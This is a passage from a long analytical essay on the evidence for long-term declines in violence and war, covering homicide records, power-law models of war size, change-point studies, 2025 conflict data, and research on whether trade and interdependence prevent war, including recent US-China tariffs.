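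Two other anthropologists, Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, made a similar argument in the same year (described in Scientific American's *Steven Pinker*). They compared war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without states, and the countries that fought in the two world wars. Larger societies lost more people, but a smaller share of their population. Falk thinks small societies are more vulnerable rather than more violent, since one successful raid can kill a large part of a village.

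Pinker calls this "mindless curve-fitting". The Soviet Union lost far more people than India in the Second World War because Hitler invaded it, and population had little to do with the difference. Falk and Hildebolt also chose the two worst wars that states have fought, which leaves out all the years when most states were at peace. But Falk is right that a low death rate does not show that a society's members are gentle, because its soldiers may be killing people elsewhere.

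The death rate can also fall because people cooperate on a larger scale. Suppose 100 villages of 300 people each lose two people a year fighting one another. A conqueror unites them and stops the feuds, but his new kingdom loses an average of 60 people a year fighting a rival. Deaths fall from 200 a year to 60, or from 667 per 100,000 people to 200. The villagers are much safer, and the widening claim is true of them, but each war is now far bigger.

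### Murder in Europe

The fall in European homicide is the clearest of the three declines. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in the 1930s that Europeans had been growing less violent for centuries, and the criminologist Manuel Eisner later gathered the records to test the idea. He estimates that England's homicide rate fell from over 20 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about one in the twentieth. Pinker estimates that homicide fell 10-fold to 50-fold across Europe.

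Medieval murder rates are rough estimates because nobody knows exactly how many people lived in each county. Better medicine also explains part of the fall, since a man who died of a stab wound in 1300 might survive it today. But the English rate had already dropped to around two per 100,000 people a year by the eighteenth century, long before surgeons could do much for stabbing victims.

These records are evidence of cooperation only within groups. While Europeans were becoming less likely to murder one another, their governments were conquering large parts of Asia, Africa and the Americas.

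### Eighty years is a short time

Wars differ enormously in size. The standard Correlates of War dataset lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, over 2,000 times as many. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large wars are rare but far more common than they would be on a bell curve.

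The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the mid-twentieth century that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law. In Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fits one to wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths:

probability of at least *x* deaths ∝ *x*<sup>−0.53</sup>

Wars become about 70% rarer with each tenfold increase in battle deaths. Out of 100 wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, we should expect about 30 to reach 100,000, nine to reach a million and two or three to reach 10 million.

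Clauset imagines a country where heights follow a power law but have the same average as Americans' heights today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring the population in random order could go a long time without meeting a giant and conclude that there weren't any.

The long peace since 1945 is some evidence that the world has become safer, but not much. Suppose the chance of a war as large as the Second World War is 1% each year. The chance of avoiding one for 80 years is then 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 45%. If something had halved the yearly risk in 1945, the chance would be about 67%. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now think it about 60% likely that the risk halved.

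A single great war can also undo a long decline in violence. By one middle estimate, the Second World War killed 73 million of the world's 2.3 billion people in six years. That is about 530 deaths per 100,000 people a year, almost exactly Pinker's average for societies without states.

### The case that nothing has changed

That estimate comes from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed at least 3,000 people, including massacres by dictators as well as wars. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in how often large conflicts began over the last 500 years, the period with the better records. Their results barely changed when they allowed for large errors or missing conflicts.

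They also estimate that the true average size of a conflict is at least 1.5 times the average in the data. If a disaster that kills a million people has a one-in-200 chance of happening each year, it kills 5,000 people a year on average. But a historian with 100 years of records has a 61% chance of finding no such disaster, and in that case would put the average at zero. The worst possible wars may likewise be missing from the record because they haven't happened yet.

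Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace could have arisen by chance. He kept the dates on which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real list, so the chance that any given war would be large never changed. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the top quarter. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. In 62% of the simulated histories, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. About 11% had a period as violent as the one that included both world wars.

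In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) estimates that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Even if no large war had happened anywhere after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner. He concludes that any change was probably not dramatic, but doesn't claim to have shown that there was none.

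The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was gloomier. In *Only the Dead* (Braumoeller 2021, first published in 2019), he found that the rate at which states started conflicts rose for nearly two centuries and fell only after the Cold War. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary from his research group, adds that extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than in the 1930s. He also found that the rate at which conflicts start depends heavily on the international order of the time.

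### The case that war declined after 1950

Failing to detect a change is weak evidence that there wasn't one, especially with so few large wars to study. Other researchers have therefore looked for a change point, a date after which wars seem to follow a different pattern.

*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used the same 95 wars as Clauset and found signs of a change, most likely around the Korean War. Hjort says in Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

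In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used the data to estimate when the pattern of deaths changed, without fixing the number of changes in advance. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and less consistently in the 1830s and 1994. Both world wars fell between the changes around 1910 and 1950, so the 1950 change may mark the end of an exceptionally violent period rather than the start of an exceptionally peaceful one.

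The result can also depend on whether researchers count deaths or deaths per head. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied 570 wars, including civil wars, from 1816 to 2007. Using raw deaths, he found that the probability of a decline never rose above 37%. When he divided deaths by world population, the probability passed 66%, and the most likely date was 1947.

Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because it assumes that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become more violent. Since population has grown so much, the calculation will nearly always show a decline. But the death rate is still the right figure for judging how dangerous the world is for a person living in it. In 2018 India had over 12 times as many murders as El Salvador, but El Salvador's murder rate was more than 16 times India's, so most people would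 have been safer in India. The number and size of wars seem more relevant to whether states have become less aggressive.

The best evidence for a decline doesn't need the adjustment. The Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look far more peaceful than it was. *After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel) points out that the list leaves out many of the century's wars because Britain or France did not recognise both sides as states. It includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies were conquering much of both.

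Spagat and his colleagues instead used Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths. Up to 1950, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is less than one in 10,000. For wars above the median size, the expected number was about 40 and the actual number was 28. A number that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

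Neither side can settle whether the very largest wars have become less frequent, because there have been too few of them. Four wars after 1950 killed more than 100,000 people in battle, compared with seven in the previous half-century and three in the nineteenth century. Spagat and colleagues calculate that their test would probably miss a 30% slowdown even for wars of above-median size, and it would do worse for larger wars.

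Battle deaths are also an imperfect measure of war. Fazal argues that better medicine makes recent wars look smaller by saving wounded soldiers. Spagat and his colleagues agree that this happens, but note that battle deaths also leave out most victims of older wars. Project Mars records about 100,000 battle deaths in the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, while historians think tens of millions of people died in all.

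I find the evidence that there have been fewer conventional wars since 1950 fairly convincing. I don't put much weight on the claim that a war on the scale of the world wars has become less likely, because neither the length of the peace nor the change-point studies can establish it.

### How small wars become enormous

Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that researchers have studied how wars start but have hardly studied why some escalate. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) have since studied this in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, using yearly deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's. In civil wars the level of fighting often stayed the same, and a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall.

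This makes the final size of a war very hard to predict. A war that kills 5,000 people in its first year will kill 500,000 in its third if it escalates tenfold twice. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, which limits how bad they get. Wars between states don't seem to do this, although Clauset and his colleagues had only 18 that lasted more than a year. If they are right, a world with few wars between states could still become extremely violent because one of them kept escalating. They say claims of a lasting trend towards fewer or smaller wars are still controversial.

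### The wars of 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The previous record was 61, in 2024 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2025). Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. They included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel. Thirteen conflicts killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992.

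| Type of violence in 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| **All organised violence** | About 244,600 |
| **War between Russia and Ukraine** | At least 94,700 |
| **Deliberate killing of civilians** | About 76,500 |
| **Fighting between groups other than states** | About 14,500 |

Deliberate killings of civilians caused more than five times as many deaths as in 2024, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed fewer people than in any year since 2013. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) also uses UCDP data but gives a total of over 255,000 deaths, so even current totals depend on how people count.

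With about 8.2 billion people in the world, UCDP's total equals 3 conflict deaths per 100,000 people. That is far below the rate during the Second World War, but UCDP counts only direct deaths it can document, while many historical estimates include deaths from famine and disease.

The figures show that the drop in violence after the Cold War was not permanent, but they do not establish whether violence has declined over centuries. The record number of conflicts does not refute such a decline, because UCDP counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, there are far more independent states than in 1946, and 80 years is a small part of the history that Pinker describes. The low death rate does not confirm a decline either, because a long run without a giant war proves little.

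Large wars could also weaken the statistical case for a decline since 1950. Spagat and his colleagues calculated that if four wars in the top quarter by raw battle deaths began in the 20 years after 2011, the slowdown in wars of that size would no longer be statistically significant. They counted Ukraine as one, and the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region may well be another.

### Was technology the cause?

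Technology advanced throughout the period, so any lasting decline in violence will coincide with better technology whether or not technology caused it. The timing of each decline is more informative about its cause.

Pinker links a fivefold fall in violent death to the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. But the early European farmers with the broken skulls, who had no states, don't seem to have lived especially peacefully. Morris, who credits governments with making people safer, dates the first states to three or four thousand years after people domesticated plants and animals. On this account, farming made people safer only much later, by making states possible, and on its own it gave them more to fight over.

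In England, most of the fall in homicide came before the steam engine could have had much effect. Stronger royal courts and changing ideas about honour are more plausible causes. Democracy can't explain it either, since most people had no vote. Murder rates also still differ widely between countries with similar technology, and the American rate is more than ten times Japan's.

The history of war is even less consistent with technology having a steady effect. The first half of the twentieth century had much better technology than the nineteenth, and far more deaths in war. Advances in technology have also had opposite effects on the size of armies. Van Weezel cites research linking railways to the larger armies that states raised from 1859 onwards, and guided missiles to the smaller ones they have kept since about 1970.

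Spagat and his colleagues mostly give political reasons for the slowdown after 1950. In Korea, each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country, failed with terrible losses, and settled for roughly the old border. The great powers learned from this to limit their wars. Later, most colonies became independent, the United Nations sent peacekeepers, and the Cold War ended. Democracy may also have helped, since established democracies have rarely fought each other, but they were also mostly allies against the Soviet Union.

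Nuclear weapons are the technology most likely to have kept the great powers from fighting. If they did, it was through fear, and at the risk of a war far worse than any in the data.

Wealth is the hardest cause to separate from technology, because the two grow together. Rich countries seldom fight each other, perhaps because an invader can seize farmland or a mine more easily than engineers' skills, or because they would lose too much trade by fighting.

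## Does trade prevent war?

Trade can make war less attractive in two ways. It gives both sides something to lose, so they would accept a wider range of settlements rather than fight. It also gives them less reason to seize a neighbour's resources, such as a coal mine, because they can buy the coal instead.

Montesquieu wrote that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace" (quoted in Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008, *Make Trade Not War?*). He reasoned that two nations that trade depend on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Political scientists now call this economic interdependence, meaning how much two states would lose by breaking off trade and investment with each other. Kant predicted in 1795 that the spirit of commerce, which he thought could not exist alongside war, would sooner or later take hold of every nation.

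The English journalist Norman Angell added the argument about conquest in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He said that modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, which an invader would destroy by seizing them. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks too. If the army left English property alone, the English would still own it and no German would be richer.

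The illusion in Angell's title was the belief that conquest pays. He thought statesmen who held that belief might well start a war, though people often remember him as saying, just before the First World War, that a great war was impossible. The war then ruined winners and losers alike, much as he had warned. He was less right about conquest in general. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies it occupied, because people mostly keep working when they need to eat.

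### The summer of 1914

The First World War is hard to explain if trade prevents war. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) cites estimates that world trade per head grew by more than a third in each decade from 1881 to 1913. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest customers, but they fought for four years and each tried to cut off the other's food supply.

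The obvious reading is that interdependence failed to prevent the First World War because leaders cared more about security, allies and prestige than about the trade they knew a war would wreck. Some historians go further, including William Mulligan, whose *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* (reviewed in Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*) treats trade and finance as sources of tension.

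The political scientists Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, read the same events differently. Western Europe's powers traded heavily with each other and generally settled their crises without bloodshed. Crises among the less interdependent powers of eastern Europe regularly turned violent, and the war began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, before spreading west through alliances. As the crises piled up, the western powers tried to make their promises to their eastern partners more credible, and so let the states with the least to lose from fighting decide whether to go to war.

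Serbia fits this account well. In 1906 Austria-Hungary, which bought most of Serbia's exports, closed its border to Serbian pigs to force Serbia to comply. Serbia found other buyers, so by 1914 the two countries had much less trade to lose than ten years earlier.

Germany and Russia fit Gartzke and Lupu's account badly, since Germany was Russia's largest trading partner and declared war on it anyway. Even if Gartzke and Lupu are right about where the war started, interdependence among the western powers did not keep them out of it. On their account, trade may still restrain trading partners from fighting each other, but it can't be relied on to keep a country safe when its allies quarrel. One war can't settle whether trade prevents war, so researchers turned to thousands of cases.

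### Pairs of countries, year by year

Most of these researchers treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation. They ask whether the pair had a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against the other. Few such disputes become wars.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett made the best-known case that trade reduces conflict. In *The Kantian Peace*, they studied 1885 to 1992 and found that trade reduced disputes, as did democracy and shared membership of international organisations. They measured trade as a share of GDP for the less dependent country in each pair, because that country is freer to start a dispute. They also had to separate the effect of trade from that of democracy, since democracies trade more. Their 2001 book covered 2,300 disputes and found 50% fewer between two highly democratic countries, according to Scientific American's *Perpetual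 Peace*.

Katherine Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Economic Interdependence* (1996). She studied 14,341 observations from 1870 to 1938, which included 270 disputes and 14 wars. Pairs of countries with extensive economic ties were more likely to have disputes, but the ties had no detectable effect on whether they went to war. With so few wars, she could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. She did find that trade was most likely to bring peace when the two countries depended on each other about equally.

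Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Barbieri measures a country's dependence on a partner by that partner's share of its total trade, while Oneal and Russett use trade with the partner as a share of GDP. Suppose a poor country's foreign trade equals 2% of its GDP, and half of that trade is with one neighbour. It depends heavily on the neighbour by Barbieri's measure (50% of trade), but hardly at all by Oneal and Russett's (1% of GDP). Oneal and Russett's measure fits the theory better, because governments are supposed to be restrained by how much their country would lose.

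Distance matters even more. Neighbours trade a lot because they are close, and they fight for the same reason. In this invented example, heavy trade halves the risk of a dispute for every kind of pair:

| | Trade heavily | Trade little |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbouring pairs** | 80 pairs, risk 4% a year | 20 pairs, risk 8% a year |
| **Distant pairs** | 50 pairs, risk 0.1% a year | 950 pairs, risk 0.2% a year |
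| **All pairs together** | 2.5% a year | 0.36% a year |

Taken alone, the bottom row makes heavy traders look seven times as prone to conflict. Barbieri controlled for whether countries shared a border, but Martin and colleagues point out that she did not control for the distance between them.

Country size also makes it hard to isolate the effect of trade on war. In the gravity model, trade between two countries is proportional to the product of their sizes and falls with the distance between them. Hegre (2009), in *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?*, notes that the model also predicts disputes well. For example, Paraguay and Nepal are small and far apart, so they trade little and have little to fight about.

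Conflict also reduces trade, so two countries may trade heavily because they are at peace. Two teams tried to allow for this by estimating both effects at once, and reported that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett reanalysed the same data in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010). One team had left out the distance between countries when explaining disputes, and the other had not adequately allowed for the countries' size. After correcting both problems, they found that trade and conflict each reduced the other.

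The finding still depends on which pairs of countries researchers include. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal, 1999) found no link between trade and disputes across all pairs from 1950 to 1992, but it did find one among pairs that were neighbours or included a major power. Focusing on those pairs is sensible, since Paraguay and Nepal would not fight whatever they traded, but researchers can also choose that focus after seeing the results.

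### What jet aircraft did to trade

A better test would use changes in trade between two countries that were caused by something unrelated to how well they get on. In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) come close to this by using the history of aviation. From the 1960s onwards, long-range jets and dedicated freighters made it much cheaper to send goods by air. Pairs of countries with a long sea route but a short air route between them gained most.

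Christopher Meissner, one of the four economists, describes the method in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so jets changed little for them. If trade reduces conflict, pairs like Lithuania and Iraq should have become more peaceful relative to pairs like Germany and Norway.

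Using data from 1962 to 2014, Feng and colleagues estimate that doubling the trade between two countries cuts their risk of militarised conflict by roughly 30%. When countries traded more with each other, their governments also became less likely to regard each other as strategic rivals. The results were similar when the economists looked at the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia.

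This is the most relevant evidence because it follows the whole chain from a new technology to more trade to less conflict. But aircraft are also used for bombing, and they carry tourists, students and diplomats. If easier travel made governments friendlier for reasons other than trade, the method would overstate the effect of trade. New transport can also leave each side unsure how much the other is gaining, which makes it harder to reach a deal. So containers and railways may not have had the same effect as jets.

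In *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, Panza and Song study a much older technology, the sailing ship. Wind patterns and tropical cyclones, which no European government controlled, made Atlantic trade easier in some years than in others. Between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries, the growth of that trade lowered the likelihood of a conflict breaking out within Europe by 14.35%, from 2.30% to just under 2%. Wages rose, armies shrank, and governments had more trade to lose by fighting each other. Much of the trade depended on enslaved Africans, so Europeans were cooperating with one another at the expense of people they excluded.

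### Why investors might matter more than merchants

In the bargaining model of war, a state can demand more from a rival that has more to lose, so making war more damaging doesn't reliably prevent it. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer made this objection to the usual theory in *Investing in the Peace* (2001). They proposed instead that economic ties help prevent war by helping states find out how serious their rivals are.

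Suppose a threat of war would scare off foreign investment worth 8. A leader who values the disputed territory at 20 may still make the threat, while one who values it at 3 will not. The threat is therefore credible even though nobody has mobilised an army. Global capital markets are much larger than trade in goods and react within hours, so they should do more than trade to make threats credible. Gartzke and colleagues found that financial ties were associated with fewer disputes, even after accounting for trade and democracy.

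Gartzke later argued, in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), that open markets and economic development explain the apparent peace between democracies. Allan Dafoe re-examined that claim in 2011 and found that democracy still had an effect. The signalling argument doesn't depend on Gartzke's larger claim, but it does require leaders to be exposed to financial markets. A government that has closed its economy or saved a large reserve of foreign currency can bluff with less economic damage.

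### A trading partner you can replace

Martin and colleagues asked why the great expansion of world trade after 1970 had not done more to prevent wars. They answered that globalisation gives countries more partners as well as more trade.

Suppose a landlocked country buys all its fuel from one neighbour, and a war between them would cut off the supply and cost it 60. It then builds a pipeline to the coast, so it could replace the neighbour's fuel for an extra 10. A war would now cost it 50 less, even if it still buys just as much from the neighbour. Trade between two countries should therefore lower their risk of war, while openness to trade with other countries should raise it.

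Martin and colleagues tested this on over 220,000 observations from 1950 to 2000, counting displays and uses of force as well as wars. They used trade figures from four years earlier, so that a conflict could not affect the trade figures used to predict it. They also allowed for distance, democracy, alliances, how similarly the countries voted at the United Nations, and two decades of past conflicts. Then they calculated the risk of conflict in 2000 for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, and what it would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

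| Level of trade | Risk of military conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| **Actual levels in 2000** | 4.46% |
| **Trade with each other as in 1970** | 4.81% |
| **Trade with everyone else as in 1970** | 3.41% |
| **Both as in 1970** | 3.67% |

On these estimates, thirty years of globalisation made conflict between close neighbours 21% more likely. The effect was much smaller for countries 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres apart and tiny beyond that. The model also implies that globalisation makes a world war less likely, because a country at war with every other country would have no trading partners left.

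Openness to the rest of the world raised the risk of conflict in almost every version of the analysis. Trade between the two countries lowered the risk less consistently, and this effect disappeared in some versions that compared each pair only with itself over time. Martin and colleagues attribute this to poor records of trade between countries in conflict. When they used changes in trade caused by something outside the two countries' relationship, such as tariff concessions that Europe gave to poor countries, the effect became larger and clearer.

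Other economists have disputed the finding that openness to the world makes war more likely. Lee and Pyun, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), used 243,225 observations from the same half-century and found that global openness also reduced conflict, especially between countries far apart. One possible reason, according to a Cato Institute research brief, is that companies prefer to deal with peaceful countries, so attacking one neighbour can damage trade with everybody else.

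Which side is right depends on whether countries outside a war keep trading with those fighting it. Martin and colleagues found that a conflict made trade with the opponent much more costly but had little effect on trade with other countries. If that is typical, having many trading partners makes each one easier to do without. But if outside countries impose sanctions together, a country with many partners has more to lose.

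### Alliances that hold only with trade

The economists Jackson and Nei model whole networks of alliances rather than pairs of countries. In their model, a country can join with its allies to attack a victim, and the victim's other allies can defend it. The stronger side wins, after an adjustment for whether current technology favours attack or defence. A network is stable only if no country is vulnerable, no two countries could form a new alliance that would let them conquer another country, and every existing alliance protects a country that would otherwise be vulnerable.

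No network of alliances passes all three tests. The problem already appears with three equally strong countries, any two of which can defeat the third. With no alliances, two of them will form one and attack the third. If A and B are allies, C is in danger. If all three are allied to each other, A and B can still attack C, which has no other ally to defend it. Larger networks allow more elaborate arrangements, but countries still drop the alliances they don't need, and the thin network that results leaves some country open to attack.

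Trade makes stable networks of alliances possible in two ways. Countries keep alliances for commercial reasons even when they don't need them for defence, so potential victims have more allies. Countries also have less to gain by attacking an ally they trade with.

The historical record roughly matches the model. From 1816 to 1950 the average country had 2.5 alliances, and an alliance had about a 70% chance of lasting another five years. After 1950 the average was 10.5 alliances, and the chance was 95%. Jackson and Nei calculate that wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90% after 1960. That figure overstates the decline, because new states added thousands of pairs too far apart to fight. Wars per country fell by two thirds, from 0.012 a year to 0.004.

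Nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time. Jackson and Nei reply that their result holds however strong or weak the weapons are. In their model, if every country had a nuclear deterrent, the stable outcome would be no alliances, which is not what happened. But world trade only recovered to its 1914 level during the 1960s, after NATO and the Warsaw Pact had divided Europe between them, so the alliances may have come first and encouraged the trade. CSIS reports an estimate that NATO membership raises trade between members by 12–27% in the long run.

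### Expecting to be cut off

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when the Americans froze Japanese assets and stopped the sales. Japan had perhaps two years' supply in storage. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and went on to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders respond more to the trade they expect in future than to the trade they have now. Suppose a country gains 10 a year by importing from a supplier, is planning for the next ten years, and could seize another source for a net gain of 40. If it expects the trade to continue, peace is worth 100, which is more than it would gain by fighting. If it expects the supplier to cut it off after two years, peace is worth only 20, which is less than it would gain by fighting. Its current trade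 is the same in both cases. Its dependence on imports makes the second case more dangerous, because a country that needed nothing from abroad wouldn't care about being cut off.

This is a commitment problem, because the importer can't hold the supplier to a promise to keep selling. Copeland's view would also explain why studies of current trade have conflicting results, since countries trading the same amount could either expect that trade to continue or fear losing it.

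In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, one reviewer shares Copeland's view that leaders worry about access to markets but doubts his theory and research design. Any trade that a war would interrupt lies in the future, so the older theory was always partly about expectations. Historians usually have to infer what leaders expected from documents written around the time of a decision. Because historians already know what was decided, they can easily find fears that fit the theory. Japan is also an imperfect example, because the embargo was a response to its conquests in China and Indochina, so its aggression came before the loss of trade as well as after it.

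The less dependent side can also use the fear of losing trade to coerce its partner, as the economist Albert Hirschman showed in 1945. If one side would lose 50 from a break in trade and the other would lose 5, the second can threaten to break it off and demand large concessions for not doing so. The threat involves no force, but the partner may decide to escape its dependence while it still can, by finding other suppliers or by seizing what it needs.

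### Russian gas

Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021, according to the International Energy Agency. German governments had encouraged the trade for decades, partly because they hoped it would make Russia a safer neighbour. Russia still invaded Ukraine in February 2022, though it risked losing its best customers.

This seriously undermines the idea that trade with Europe as a whole would restrain Russia. It less clearly undermines the theory that trade between two countries discourages war between them, because Russia attacked Ukraine, not Germany. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports had fallen from about a quarter before 2014 to about 5% in 2021. But much of that fall resulted from Russia's seizure of Crimea, which happened when the two countries still traded heavily.

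The pipelines fit Martin and colleagues' argument better. Russia once sent most of its gas for Europe through Ukraine, so a war there would have threatened its income. It then reduced its dependence on Ukraine by building other routes, including the Nord Stream pipeline under the Baltic, which opened in 2011. Even after the war began, some Russian gas kept crossing Ukraine until the transit contract ran out at the end of 2024.

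Expectations mattered too, though not quite as Copeland describes. After Crimea, Europe went on buying gas, and in 2015 European companies agreed to help build a second Nord Stream. Russian leaders therefore had some reason to think that the trade would survive another attack. If so, it gave them no reason to refrain from one. One could also argue that Europe's climate plans had convinced Moscow that gas sales would shrink anyway, so it had less to lose by invading. Because either expectation could explain the invasion, the case is a poor test of Copeland's theory unless somebody can show what the Russian leadership believed at the time.

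Russia gained less leverage over Europe from its gas than it had hoped. It cut deliveries during 2022 and prices soared, but Europe bought gas elsewhere and kept arming Ukraine. Europe's dependence had seemed to give Russia decisive leverage mainly because nobody had yet tried to do without Russian gas whatever the cost.

### Tariffs and export controls

The United States raised tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, and uncertainty about trade policy reached a record high that month, according to the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*. China raised its own tariffs and tightened export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars and missiles. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

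Trade between the United States and China fell quickly. American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025, according to World Trade Organization (WTO) figures in Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026). China now supplies 9.3% of American imports, down from over 20% before 2018. IANS's *IMF flags impact of US-China tariff war* (2026) reports that between February 2025 and January 2026 Chinese exports to the United States fell by 22% and American exports to China by 25%.

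World trade kept growing. The WTO expects trade in goods to rise by 3.9% in 2026, even with a war in the Persian Gulf, and says the split between wider geopolitical blocs has eased. So the change is mainly that two rivals are trading less with each other while both stay open to everyone else. Martin and colleagues think this combination is the most dangerous.

The IMF's figures show how easily each side can now replace trade with the other. Within a year, extra sales of the affected Chinese goods to other countries equalled 52% of the trade at risk, or 39% after allowing for growth that would probably have happened anyway. Total exports from both countries stayed within about one percentage point of their earlier path. This is good for exporters, but it also means that a complete break would cost each side less than the old trade figures suggested. However, the goods they would stop trading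 last, such as rare earths and chips, are the hardest to replace.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2008 study, applies that study's logic to the rivalry between the United States and China. It combines a detailed model of world trade with a model of negotiations that can end in war. In the combined model, the growth of trade after 1995 made war between the two countries more costly and less likely, but shifted bargaining power towards China. In the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace, but by 2015 it no longer needed to make them.

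American tariffs on China can win back some of that bargaining power, but they also give both sides less reason for restraint. If the United States cared only about what its people can buy in peacetime, its best tariff in this model would be 13%. Taking the risk of war into account lowers that to 8%. The best tariff returns to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls below 60%. The exact numbers depend on how little the two governments know about each other, which nobody can measure, but it is plausible that the risk of war is a reason for lower tariffs.

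Expectations are harder to judge than trade flows. Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, quoted in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), says that one side's attempt to become less vulnerable can make the other feel more so, and lead to a cycle of restriction and retaliation. Copeland would expect such a cycle to be dangerous. Yet in late 2025 Washington and Beijing suspended some of their harshest measures, partly because each had learned how much the other could hurt it. *The World Economy After the Trump-Xi Summit* (Wei, 2026) describes how President Trump then took the heads of Tesla, Apple, Boeing and Nvidia to Beijing in May 2026. Their companies all depend on good relations with China. This looks like the lobby for peace that Kant hoped commerce would create, though a truce over tariffs doesn't show that such a lobby could prevent a war over Taiwan.

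Global trade rules are weakening as well. About 72% of world trade in goods still takes place on the WTO's standard terms, which require countries to offer all members the same tariffs, down from 80% two years earlier. Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10* (2026) reports a WTO scenario in which trade cooperation is organised around rival blocs and world exports in 2050 are 18.6% lower than otherwise. Countries might then cooperate closely within their own bloc but have little trade to lose by fighting rival blocs.

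### How large is the effect?

Feng and colleagues estimate that each doubling of trade lowers the risk of conflict by 30%, which is probably near the top of the plausible range. Martin and colleagues' main figures imply a reduction of only about 5%. Trade between the typical pair of close neighbours rose by 154% from 1970 to 2000, and they estimate that this lowered the pair's risk of conflict by about 7%. Their other estimates are larger, so the true effect of a doubling may well lie between 5% and 30%.

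Suppose two countries have a 1% yearly risk of a militarised dispute, and their trade falls by a quarter, about as much as American trade with China did. If each doubling of trade cuts the risk by 5%, the risk rises to about 1.02%. If each doubling cuts it by 30%, the risk rises to about 1.16%. Governments should care about an increase of that size when the dispute could involve nuclear weapons, but it is small compared with the effect of a territorial claim or a change of leader. The estimates mainly concern disputes, most of which kill few people or none. The evidence that trade prevents full-scale wars is weaker, because there have been so few to study.

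The average also includes cases where trade makes war more likely. A country that depends on a supplier and expects to be cut off may fight sooner than one that never traded. Trade gives a country little reason to avoid war if it can easily replace its neighbour as a customer, or expects to keep selling even if it goes to war. And 1914 suggests that alliances can draw two countries into war with each other despite strong commercial reasons for peace.

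Technology that makes trade cheaper for everyone has opposing effects on countries' incentives to avoid war. Air transport, for example, makes it easier for Lithuania and Iraq to trade with each other, which gives them more to lose by fighting. It also makes it easier for both to trade with dozens of other suppliers, so each could more easily manage without the other if they did fight.

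## Does cooperation extend to outsiders and weaker peoples?

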